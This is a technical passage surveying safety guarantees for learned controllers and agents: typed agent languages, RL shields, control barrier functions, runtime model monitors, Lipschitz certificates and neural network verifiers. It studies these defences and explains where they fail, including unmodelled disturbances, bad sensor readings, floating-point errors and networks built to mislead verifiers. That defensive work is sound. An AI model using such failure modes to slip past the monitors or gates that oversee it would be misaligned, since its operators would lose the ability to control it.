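The type systems in TACIT and ELBA limit effects because their types record effects. Other work on agents uses the term "type safety" for something weaker. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small typed language for assembling agents from model calls, tools, loops and branches. Its type safety theorem guarantees that when evaluation of a well-typed agent ends, either the agent returns a value of the declared type or a guard (an explicit test on an output) fails. The proof, which Liu checked in Coq (now called Rocq), assumes that every tool returns a result.

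In this language, every model call has the type `Str → Str`, meaning that it takes text and returns text. The theorem rules out an agent that passes a pair of values to a component that expects text, but not one that emails a password to a stranger, because the email tool can also take text and return text.

According to a second theorem, a loop with a limit of n unfolds at most n times. The proof assumes that each pass through the loop calls the loop again at most once, but the typing rule doesn't require this. If the body calls the loop twice, a limit of 2 allows three unfoldings, one at the first level and two at the second. The loop still ends, and the limit is correct for the usual agent loop, which continues or stops after each step. But the theorem is too general, and so is the limit on costs Liu derives from it.

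Liu also used the language to check 835 agent configurations from GitHub, and the tool reported at least one error in 94.1 per cent of them. Not all of these configurations would fail, because many projects define the missing parts in Python code outside the configuration file. Of 50 reported errors that Liu checked by hand, 23 were false alarms of this kind. A version of the tool that also read the Python code removed 22 of the 23.

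Sterling also relies on types in Agentic Redux, the architecture behind his shared-budget example. He attributes its safety to "type-theoretic properties", but the types only help to ensure that no agent bypasses the central check on proposals. The check itself protects the budget, because the types allow a budget of −5,000 as well as one of 100,000.

Sterling advises builders to add a separate monitor for the behaviour that the types should prevent, because real software has bugs. He also lets people with authority over the system commit decisions that break an invariant, as long as those decisions have the correct type.

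## Keeping a learned controller inside a safe set of states

A gate can keep a bank account safe by refusing every action, but a moving car can still crash if its gate does the same. The designer of the car's gate therefore has to work out in advance which states still leave a way to avoid a crash.

Control engineers do this with a controlled invariant set. A set of states C is controlled invariant if, from every state in C, at least one available action keeps the system in C, whatever its surroundings do. Take the car from the comparison with type soundness, which can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If d is its distance to a wall in metres and v its speed in metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop, so a suitable set is

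C = all states with d ≥ v²/10

At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the wall, the car is in C because it needs only 40 metres to stop. Full braking keeps it in C because the distance to the wall, d, and the stopping distance, v²/10, both fall at the rate v, so the car stops with 10 metres to spare. At the same speed but 30 metres from the wall, the car is outside C.

A gate satisfies preservation if it admits only actions that keep the system in C. It also satisfies progress, because the definition of C guarantees that such an action exists. But the definition refers to available actions, which depend on the hardware and the road. If ice reduces braking deceleration to 2 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 100 metres, and C is no longer controlled invariant.

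### Shielding: working backwards from the forbidden states

A program can compute the safe set for a system with finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, and calls the resulting gate a shield.

The designer supplies a safety specification and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The abstraction may allow behaviour that never happens in reality, but it must not leave out anything that does. Together they define a game. In each turn the environment makes any move the abstraction allows, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state. The program finds the states from which the system can avoid losing as follows:

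1. Start with all states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The states that remain form the winning region, the largest controlled invariant set in the model. The shield admits an action only if it leads to a state in this region. No filter on actions can ensure safety from the removed states. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls trying to do so "hopeless" and considers only runs that start in the winning region.

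One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither fill up nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the worst case the level rises by 2 litres per second while the valve is open, so working backwards from a full tank gives these limits, in whole litres:

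| Seconds the valve must still stay open | Levels that can lead to a full tank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 or more |
| 1 | 98 or more |
| 2 | 96 or more |
| 3 (the valve is about to open) | 94 or more |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could empty it. The full game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

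A shield can give the controller a list of admissible actions before the controller chooses, or replace an inadmissible choice afterwards. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls these a pre-shield and a post-shield and derives both from the same winning strategy, so they admit the same actions. A post-shield works with a controller that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

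Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. A loose abstraction therefore reduces performance. For example, if the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

An abstraction that leaves out real behaviour is worse, because a fault that the designer did not foresee can switch the protection off. The shield has to be correct only for environments that fit the abstraction, so the game counts as won once the environment does something the abstraction excludes. In the tank's game, this leads to a permanently won state in which the shield allows every action.

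In one experiment, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. This was enough because the car moves only about 23 pixels forward during its sharpest quarter turn. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The shielded network never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

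The shield has to stay in place after training. When a post-shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the learner may receive the safe action's reward, so training does not discourage it from proposing the unsafe action. Even penalizing the learner instead does not guarantee that its final policy avoids unsafe actions.

According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computation needed to build and solve the game grows linearly with the number of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the system. A robot described by ten quantities with 100 possible values each has 10²⁰ states.

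### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions define a safe set without listing its states. The designer chooses a function h that assigns a number to every state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 for exactly the safe states. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that if h is smooth and its slope is never zero on the boundary, where h = 0, a system stays in the safe set exactly when h is never falling while the system is on the boundary. This condition does not constrain the controller inside the set, where there is still time to react.

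Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a version that applies everywhere. Write ḣ(x, u) for the rate at which h changes in state x under the command u. Then h is a control barrier function if, for every state x, there is an available command u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. The closer the system comes to the boundary, the more slowly h may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Earlier versions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which would forbid a vehicle from ever moving closer to an obstacle.

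A filter then sits between the network and the motors. In each control cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_network‖² over all u with ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the network's command satisfies the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the closest command that does. In the models that Ames and colleagues consider, ḣ depends linearly on u, so a computer can find this command quickly. When there is only one condition and no limit on the commands, a formula gives the answer.

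### A vehicle that approaches a wall

Suppose a network sets the speed u of a small vehicle towards a wall, and h is the distance to the wall. Then ḣ = −u. With α(h) = 0.5h the condition becomes −u ≥ −0.5h, or

u ≤ 0.5h

At 4 metres, the filter reduces a command of 5 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves a command of 1 m/s unchanged. If the network always outputs 5 m/s, the vehicle moves at the limit, and its distance from the wall after t seconds is 4e^(−0.5t) metres, so it keeps getting closer but never touches the wall.

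A slope or a gust that the model leaves out might push the vehicle towards the wall at 0.3 m/s. At the filter's limit, the distance h then changes at the rate −0.5h − 0.3, which reaches zero only at h = −0.6, or 0.6 metres behind the wall's surface. The vehicle therefore hits the wall after about 4.1 seconds, even though the filter has worked as designed.

Subtracting 0.3 from the limit restores the guarantee. If u ≤ 0.5h − 0.3 and the push is at most 0.3, the distance changes at a rate of at least −(0.5h − 0.3) − 0.3 = −0.5h, as in the original proof. The table gives the distance to the wall when the network always outputs 5 m/s.

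| Time | Limit 0.5h, no push | Limit 0.5h, push of 0.3 m/s | Limit 0.5h − 0.3, push of 0.3 m/s | Limit 0.5h − 0.3, no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.00 m | 4.00 m | 4.00 m | 4.00 m |
| 2 s | 1.47 m | 1.09 m | 1.47 m | 1.85 m |
| 4 s | 0.54 m | 0.02 m | 0.54 m | 1.06 m |
| 6 s | 0.20 m | Has hit the wall | 0.20 m | 0.77 m |

The last column shows the drawback of the margin, which is that the vehicle stays at least 0.6 metres from the wall when nothing pushes it. The new limit equals 0.5(h − 0.6), so the margin has the same effect as moving the wall 0.6 metres closer.

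The corrected filter also requires a vehicle that can reverse, because its limit is negative below 0.6 metres. If the vehicle has no reverse gear, no filter can prevent a steady push from carrying it into the wall, whatever distance it starts from.

The proof also assumes that the filter adjusts the speed continuously. If it ran only once every three seconds, a vehicle 4 metres away would travel 6 metres at 2 m/s before the next adjustment. If nothing pushes the vehicle, any interval up to two seconds is safe, because it travels at most the distance it has left before the filter runs again.

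### Uncertain dynamics and the cost of a margin

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved the general result behind this example in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Under a small, bounded disturbance, the system may leave the safe set but stays within a larger one, whose size grows with the bound on the disturbance. For the vehicle, the larger set is h ≥ −0.6. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops this weaker guarantee under the name input-to-state safety. The guarantee is useful only if the designer has left enough room between the boundary of the safe set and the actual danger.

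*Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) warns that unmodelled dynamics and disturbances can cause safety violations when a standard barrier filter is used directly. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) considers disturbances that add to the robot's commands. Its method modifies the commands to compensate, but it only guarantees that the robot stays within an enlarged version of the safe set, which depends on the size of the disturbance.

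A larger margin means more lost performance. *Robust Safe Control Synthesis with Disturbance Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) notes that a filter with a built-in margin can be conservative, depending on its tuning. The alternative in its title, a disturbance observer, estimates the disturbance while the system runs. Suppose the actual push on the vehicle is 0.1 m/s. With the worst-case margin of 0.3 m/s, the vehicle stops 0.4 metres from the wall. If an observer estimates the push to within 0.05 m/s, a margin of 0.15 m/s is enough, and the vehicle can approach to 0.1 metres. The guarantee then depends on the observer's error bound.

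A filter can also leave a robot stuck. If the goal is directly behind a round pillar and the network always steers straight at the goal, the filter removes the forward motion and nothing remains to take the robot around the pillar. The robot stops safely in front of the pillar but doesn't finish its task. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) cites two papers on these unwanted resting points.

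When safety and performance conflict, the designer can rank them. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) treat the performance goal as a soft constraint in the optimisation, which the filter may violate for a penalty, and safety as a hard constraint. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car slows below its set speed when it comes up behind a slower car.

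### Barriers from an emergency manoeuvre

In the example of the vehicle and the wall, the network set the speed directly, so h could depend on distance alone. A car's controller sets acceleration, which doesn't immediately affect how fast the distance changes, so h has to include speed as well.

One method in the survey by Ames and colleagues starts from a backup manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. For each state, h is the smallest safety margin that would occur if the system began the manoeuvre now and continued it forever. Under mild conditions, this h is a control barrier function, and the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the filter's condition. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre, h is the distance left after an emergency stop:

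h = d − v²/10

This gives the set C from the beginning of the section. For complicated machines, computing h may require simulating the manoeuvre from many states, and the difficulty grows with the number of quantities in the state.

Ames and colleagues also describe a test on a model of DURUS, a two-legged robot that had to walk across stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres means a fall. The foot has to be over the stone only when it lands, but a barrier has to apply at every moment. The designers therefore kept the moving foot inside one circle and outside another throughout the step, placing the circles so that any such path ended on the stone. In simulation, both barriers stayed at or above zero while the step lengths varied. The published evidence is a plot of the barriers, which illustrates the method but does not give a failure rate.

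The Simplex architecture uses a backup more directly. It combines a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A switch lets the complex controller run the system as long as the simple one could still take over safely.

The switch must allow for how far and how fast the car could move before the next check. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the switch checks its state every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the car covers another 2.0 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s before the next check, and it then needs 40.8 metres to stop. The switch must therefore start braking when the wall is about 42.8 metres away, although the car needs only 40 metres to stop from its current speed.

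The proof covers the switch and the simple controller, so it holds however badly the network performs. The intervention is cruder than that of a barrier filter, because the simple controller takes over completely even when slightly gentler acceleration would have been enough.

### Checking that the model still fits

All of these proofs are about a model of the physical system. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) presents a way to check during operation whether the real system still behaves like the model. If it doesn't, the proofs no longer guarantee that the system is safe.

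Their method starts from a computer-checked proof of a statement of the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

Here `ctrl` lists the choices open to the controller, and `plant` contains the differential equations for the physical motion. The statement means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies `init`, it is in a safe state after any number of rounds of control and motion. ModelPlex turns the model into two tests made of ordinary arithmetic, along with proofs that they are correct:

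- **The controller monitor** tests whether the model permits a proposed action in the current state.
- **The model monitor** tests whether the last observed step agrees with the model, including its physics.

If a car at 10 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second, the model predicts a speed of 12 m/s and a distance of 11 metres. If the sensors measure a speed of 11 m/s, perhaps because the wheels are slipping, the model monitor returns false. The model must allow a range of values, since noisy measurements almost never match a prediction exactly.

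In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) used both monitors in a method called justified speculative control. When the last step fits the model, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor permits. When it doesn't, the learner may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer some actions to others. They proved that if the environment always fits the model, every state the learner reaches is safe, during training and afterwards.

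The model monitor can detect a mismatch only after it has happened, and the first unexpected step may already be the crash. Allowing every action after a mismatch is also a questionable default for a car, because braking may still be the best choice when the model of the road is slightly wrong, even if no proof supports it.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control with two cars. The rear car was always allowed to widen the gap, but it could close the gap only if enough braking distance would remain after one control period, the same kind of test as in the Simplex example. After training, they ran each learned policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable.

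| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Without monitors | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, so the other columns are more informative. Even after 100,000 steps, the policy with monitors fell behind the car in front from 96 per cent of the starting states. By Fulton and Platzer's own figures, that is more than five times as often as the ordinary learner, although they write that their method fell behind less often. Their method also followed steadily from more starting states. However, the ordinary learner is a weak baseline, since it still crashed from 82 per cent of the starting states, which suggests that it had learned very little.

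In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5 per cent probability of moving the cars 2 units closer together, which the model did not allow for. After 100,000 training steps, the policy with monitors crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary policy from 10,561. The theorem does not apply when the simulator departs from the model, so this result shows only how the policies behaved in one simulator. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that fit the model. At the largest perturbation, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34, a difference that could be due to chance.

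Later work reduced what people have to trust. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers in *VeriPhy* to carry a proof from the model to the program that runs on the robot, and they tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. The proof still depends on the physical environment matching the model, which verified monitors check at runtime.

The monitors still need correct measurements. If the vehicle's sensor reads 0.5 metres too far, the filter allows a speed of 0.5(h + 0.5), and the vehicle hits the wall even without any push. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies as a major drawback that shields and justified speculative control work on handcrafted descriptions of the state, such as the distance to the car in front, whereas many robots receive camera images. Some component, often another neural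 network, has to turn the image into a distance. Measurements also go out of date. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes.

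## Properties built into a neural network or proved after training

A gate cannot correct a wrong distance, so when a neural network supplies a robot's distances, the gate's guarantee depends on that network. Engineers can prove some properties of the network in two ways. They can build it so that a property holds for every setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or they can train it first and then prove the property for the resulting weights.

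### Bounded and monotone outputs

The simplest built-in property is a limit on the output. Suppose the earlier layers of a network compute a number z, and the last layer turns it into a motor command:

u = 5 · tanh(z)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so u stays between −5 and 5 however training changes the earlier layers. The limit can also vary with the state. The vehicle that approached a wall was safe at speeds up to 0.5h, where h was its distance from the wall. If the last layer returns 0.5h · σ(z), where σ lies between 0 and 1, the output stays within that limit for any weights, provided that h is correct.

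A constraint on several outputs together may need a projection layer, which replaces the network's output with the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Suppose a network proposes paying 60 for each of two flights, but the total may not exceed 100. The projection layer changes the payments to 50 each, which satisfies the constraint but doesn't cover either flight. A barrier filter makes the same correction from outside the network, whereas a projection layer is part of the network during training. Type-constrained decoding similarly restricts a model's text by blocking tokens.

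Hard limits can also slow training. Suppose a network proposes a speed of 5 m/s and a layer cuts every speed above 2 m/s to exactly 2. Slightly raising or lowering the proposal doesn't change the output, so training gets no information about which way to adjust it.

A monotone network never lowers its output when an input rises. A bank might want this for a credit score that depends on income. To build such a network, an engineer can store a free parameter θ for each connection and use θ² as the weight, so that no weight is negative. The activation function, which each neuron applies to its weighted sum, must also never fall as that sum rises. ReLU, a common choice, meets this condition because it returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron's output then rises or stays level when its inputs rise, and so does the output of the whole network.

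A network with ReLU activations and non-negative weights cannot represent some useful functions, such as a credit score that rises with income and then levels off, because the slope of its output cannot decrease as an input grows. An activation function that levels off, such as tanh, avoids this limit.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant caps how fast a network's outputs change with its inputs. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

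‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean distance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to build networks for which L is known in advance. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the two together multiply distances by at most 6. The product of the layers' constants is therefore always a valid L.

The product may be far larger than the true constant, though. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

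Designers usually avoid this problem by giving every layer a constant of 1. Orthogonal matrices, such as rotations, preserve all distances, and ReLU never increases them. One method stores a matrix θ of free parameters and uses exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weight matrix, where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. For a two-by-two matrix the result is always a rotation, and training can change only its angle. The network therefore has L = 1 for every θ. A training penalty that encourages orthogonal matrices does not give this guarantee, because the matrices end up only close to orthogonal.

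The method does not extend easily to language models. These are transformers, whose attention layers multiply parts of their input by one another. A product such as x · x changes faster as x grows, so no fixed L holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

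### The certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used L to derive a guarantee for an individual input. If the logits have Lipschitz constant L and the top score leads by m, no change to the input smaller than

m / (L · √2)

can change the class. To see why, let δ be the change to the input, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the top score and in a rival's score.

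1. By the definition of L, √(a² + b²) ≤ L · ‖δ‖.
2. The lead over the rival changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the lead shrinks by at most √2 · √(a² + b²), which is at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖.
3. The lead was at least m, so it is now at least m − √2 · L · ‖δ‖. This is positive if ‖δ‖ is smaller than m / (L · √2).

The worst case occurs when the top score falls by as much as the rival's rises.

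Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a photo a score of 0.90 for "stop sign" and 0.56 for "speed limit", with all other scores lower. Then m is 0.34 and the certified radius is 0.34 / 1.414, or about 0.24. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, each scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An attacker who stays within the radius could change a single value by up to 0.24, or every value by about 0.0043, which is roughly one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

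The lead m is hard to interpret without L, because doubling all the scores doubles both and leaves the radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image erased that lead. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

A certificate shows that the network's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. If the photo shows a speed limit sign, the same calculation proves that the network will misclassify every image within 0.24 of it as a stop sign. A network that always answers "stop sign" with the same scores has an unlimited radius, yet it is wrong about every other sign. The certificate also does not cover larger changes that preserve what the image shows, such as a different camera angle.

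### The accuracy cost of a certificate

For these reasons, researchers report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures for Lipschitz networks. Its largest networks for each dataset had these results at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

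| Test images | Parameters | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The two CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images. The radius is small, and in a CIFAR image it allows a change of one step out of 255 in 1,296 of the 3,072 colour values. Hu and colleagues compare their networks only with other Lipschitz networks, so their tables do not show the full loss of accuracy from the constraint. Ordinary networks have reached about 90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, though with much more training data.

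Training for a larger radius reduces accuracy more. When Hu and colleagues trained the network with 2 billion parameters for a radius of 1, it classified 41.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly instead of 57.0 per cent, and it both correctly classified and certified only 22.4 per cent. Doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at the smaller radius by only 0.9 percentage points.

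Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant lose accuracy because each layer's constant is capped and because they are trained to give the top score a wide lead over the others. Knowing the constant does not in itself reduce accuracy. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary Lipschitz network by its constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same predictions, but its leads may be too small for useful certificates.

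### Bounds on a network with two neurons

Many networks already exist without such constraints, and some properties are hard to build in. Engineers can try to prove these after training. A very small network shows how. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and an output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(−x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y is a speed that must not exceed 1.5. The quickest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1 for the same x.

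One remedy is to split the problem at x = 0. If x is negative or zero, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

Another remedy is to bound each neuron by a straight line in x instead of a fixed number. On this range,

h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5
h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

When we add the lines, the terms in x cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split.

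### Complete solvers and VNN-COMP

A complete solver always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities to networks with ReLU neurons. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Splitting every neuron would be impractical even for small networks, since 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of cases. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast for every network.

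Solvers have nevertheless improved a lot on practical problems. An early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. By 2025, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, allowed 116 seconds for each check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports this limit and finds that the best tools now combine linear bounds with splitting, as in the example above, and run on graphics processors.

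The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the 2025 competition. It proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082, with no recorded errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which α,β-CROWN won again. It contained 3,618 problems about 553 networks, including these:

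| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state in a bounded region meets the safety conditions |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice, over ranges of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
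| Predictors of a machine part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Small changes have limited effects, the output is monotone, or it stays within a range |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The class stays the same when chosen pixels change slightly |

A problem's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool can solve it. Some of the narrowest questions are about the largest network, and a few of these allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have just two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of their test images correctly, so they are far from modern language models. Most of the image properties cover only images close to one photo, so each photo needs its own proof. The safety certificates, which resemble barrier functions, are a useful exception because a proof covers the whole region in which the controller operates.

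Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a solver reports a proof, people usually have to trust the solver's code. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests solvers on false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so a solver that claims to have proved one probably has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. The need is growing, since Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was created in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

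One entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling rather than proof. It tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, the organizers counted 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. The count rose to 437 when they accepted counterexamples that missed the exact condition by up to a millionth.

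### What happens when the weights change

A proof about a trained network applies only to the weights the network had at the time of the proof. Suppose further training raises both output weights in the two-neuron example from 1 to 1.6. The output is then 1.6 when x is 1, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. The old proof is still correct for the old weights, but it would not have shown that the new weights satisfied the limit even if they had.

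By contrast, a network whose last layer returns 1.5 · σ(z) stays within the limit however it is retrained, because the proof doesn't depend on the weights. A system that keeps learning therefore needs either built-in properties or a new check of each update.

Lipschitz networks fall partly into each group. Retraining keeps L = 1 but changes the scores, so an image may get a new class or a smaller certified radius. Recomputing the radius takes only one run of the network on that image.

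The cap on L also holds after an update only if the update changes the weights through the free parameters θ. Engineers often adapt a trained network by adding a small correction directly to its weight matrices. An orthogonal matrix plus a correction is usually no longer orthogonal, so the layer may increase distances, and the old certificates no longer apply.

### Real numbers and floating-point code

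Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

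*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that floating-point error can invalidate proofs, and presents efficient ways to find inputs on which two verifiers were wrong. Its examples start from synthetic inputs, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations that start from unaltered test images and stay within the certified radius, so the problem also affects natural inputs.

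Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier that allows for its own rounding errors, for example by widening every interval slightly, still does not guarantee correct bounds on the deployed network's output. Its bounds are correct for the output that exact arithmetic would produce, but the deployed network computes in its own order and precision, which may vary between runs. They built networks that behave differently depending on these details, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because they designed the networks to mislead verifiers, the result does not show how often ordinary networks are affected. It matters most for networks from untrusted suppliers.

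The same problem has arisen in the competition without any attacker. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues standardized the software version and hardware used to check counterexamples. They acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle the right answer for inputs very close to the boundary.

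Lipschitz certificates also depend on correct code. Some programs estimate a layer's constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. If the true constant is 1.25 and the program stops at 1, it reports a radius of 0.24 for the stop sign when the formula gives only 0.19. Methods that approach the constant from above avoid this error, because stopping early can only make the radius too small. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who wrote a verified certifier in Dafny and found exploitable flaws in an existing one. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42 per cent of a set of test images, but attacks within the certified radius succeeded on more than 1.58 per cent of the set.

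A hard limit on the output is much less sensitive to rounding, because comparing two floating-point numbers is exact. A last layer that returns the smaller of z and 1.5 cannot return a number above 1.5 on any hardware that follows the floating-point standard. The code needs a separate test only for "not a number", the special value produced by operations such as dividing zero by zero.

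## Keeping an invariant while the system learns or rewrites itself

If the state of a running system includes a network's weights and a program's code, then retraining the network or replacing a function is a state transition. A safety property continues to hold through these changes if it follows from a condition that every ordinary step and every allowed update preserves.

How much work this takes depends on what the condition describes. The table compares the payment gate's invariant with the two-neuron network's output limit of 1.5.

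| Update | b ≥ p, enforced by the gate | Output at most 1.5, proved for trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The proof still applies | Needs a new proof |
| Give the agent a new tool | The proof still applies if the tool can reach the account only through the gate | The proof still applies |
| Replace the gate's code | Needs a new proof | The proof still applies |

### Updating a program while it runs

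Programming-language researchers have studied the case in the last row of the table for servers that operators want to update without stopping. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues (2005) proved type soundness for a small language in which an update can replace functions and types while the program runs.

Suppose the payment gate stores amounts in a type called `Money`, which is a plain number, and an update turns `Money` into a number with a currency. The update has to include a function that converts the amounts already in memory, for example from 60 to 60 euros. But if the update arrives while the gate is halfway through computing p + x, the old code would try to add two values that are no longer plain numbers, and the program would get stuck.

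Stoyle and colleagues therefore allow an update to `Money` only when the old code still waiting to run does not depend on how `Money` is represented. That code may pass an amount along but may not do arithmetic on it. An analysis of the program finds suitable moments in advance. With this restriction, an update keeps the program well typed, just as an evaluation step does.

However, type safety does not guarantee that b ≥ p. Suppose a later update stores amounts in cents, and its conversion function multiplies the pending payments by 100 but leaves the balance unchanged. An account with a balance of 100 and a pending payment of 60 then has b = 100 and p = 6,000. Both are still numbers, but the invariant is false before the new gate handles any requests. The designer of a new gate has to prove that both the conversion and the gate's own steps preserve the invariant.

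### Agents that acquire new tools

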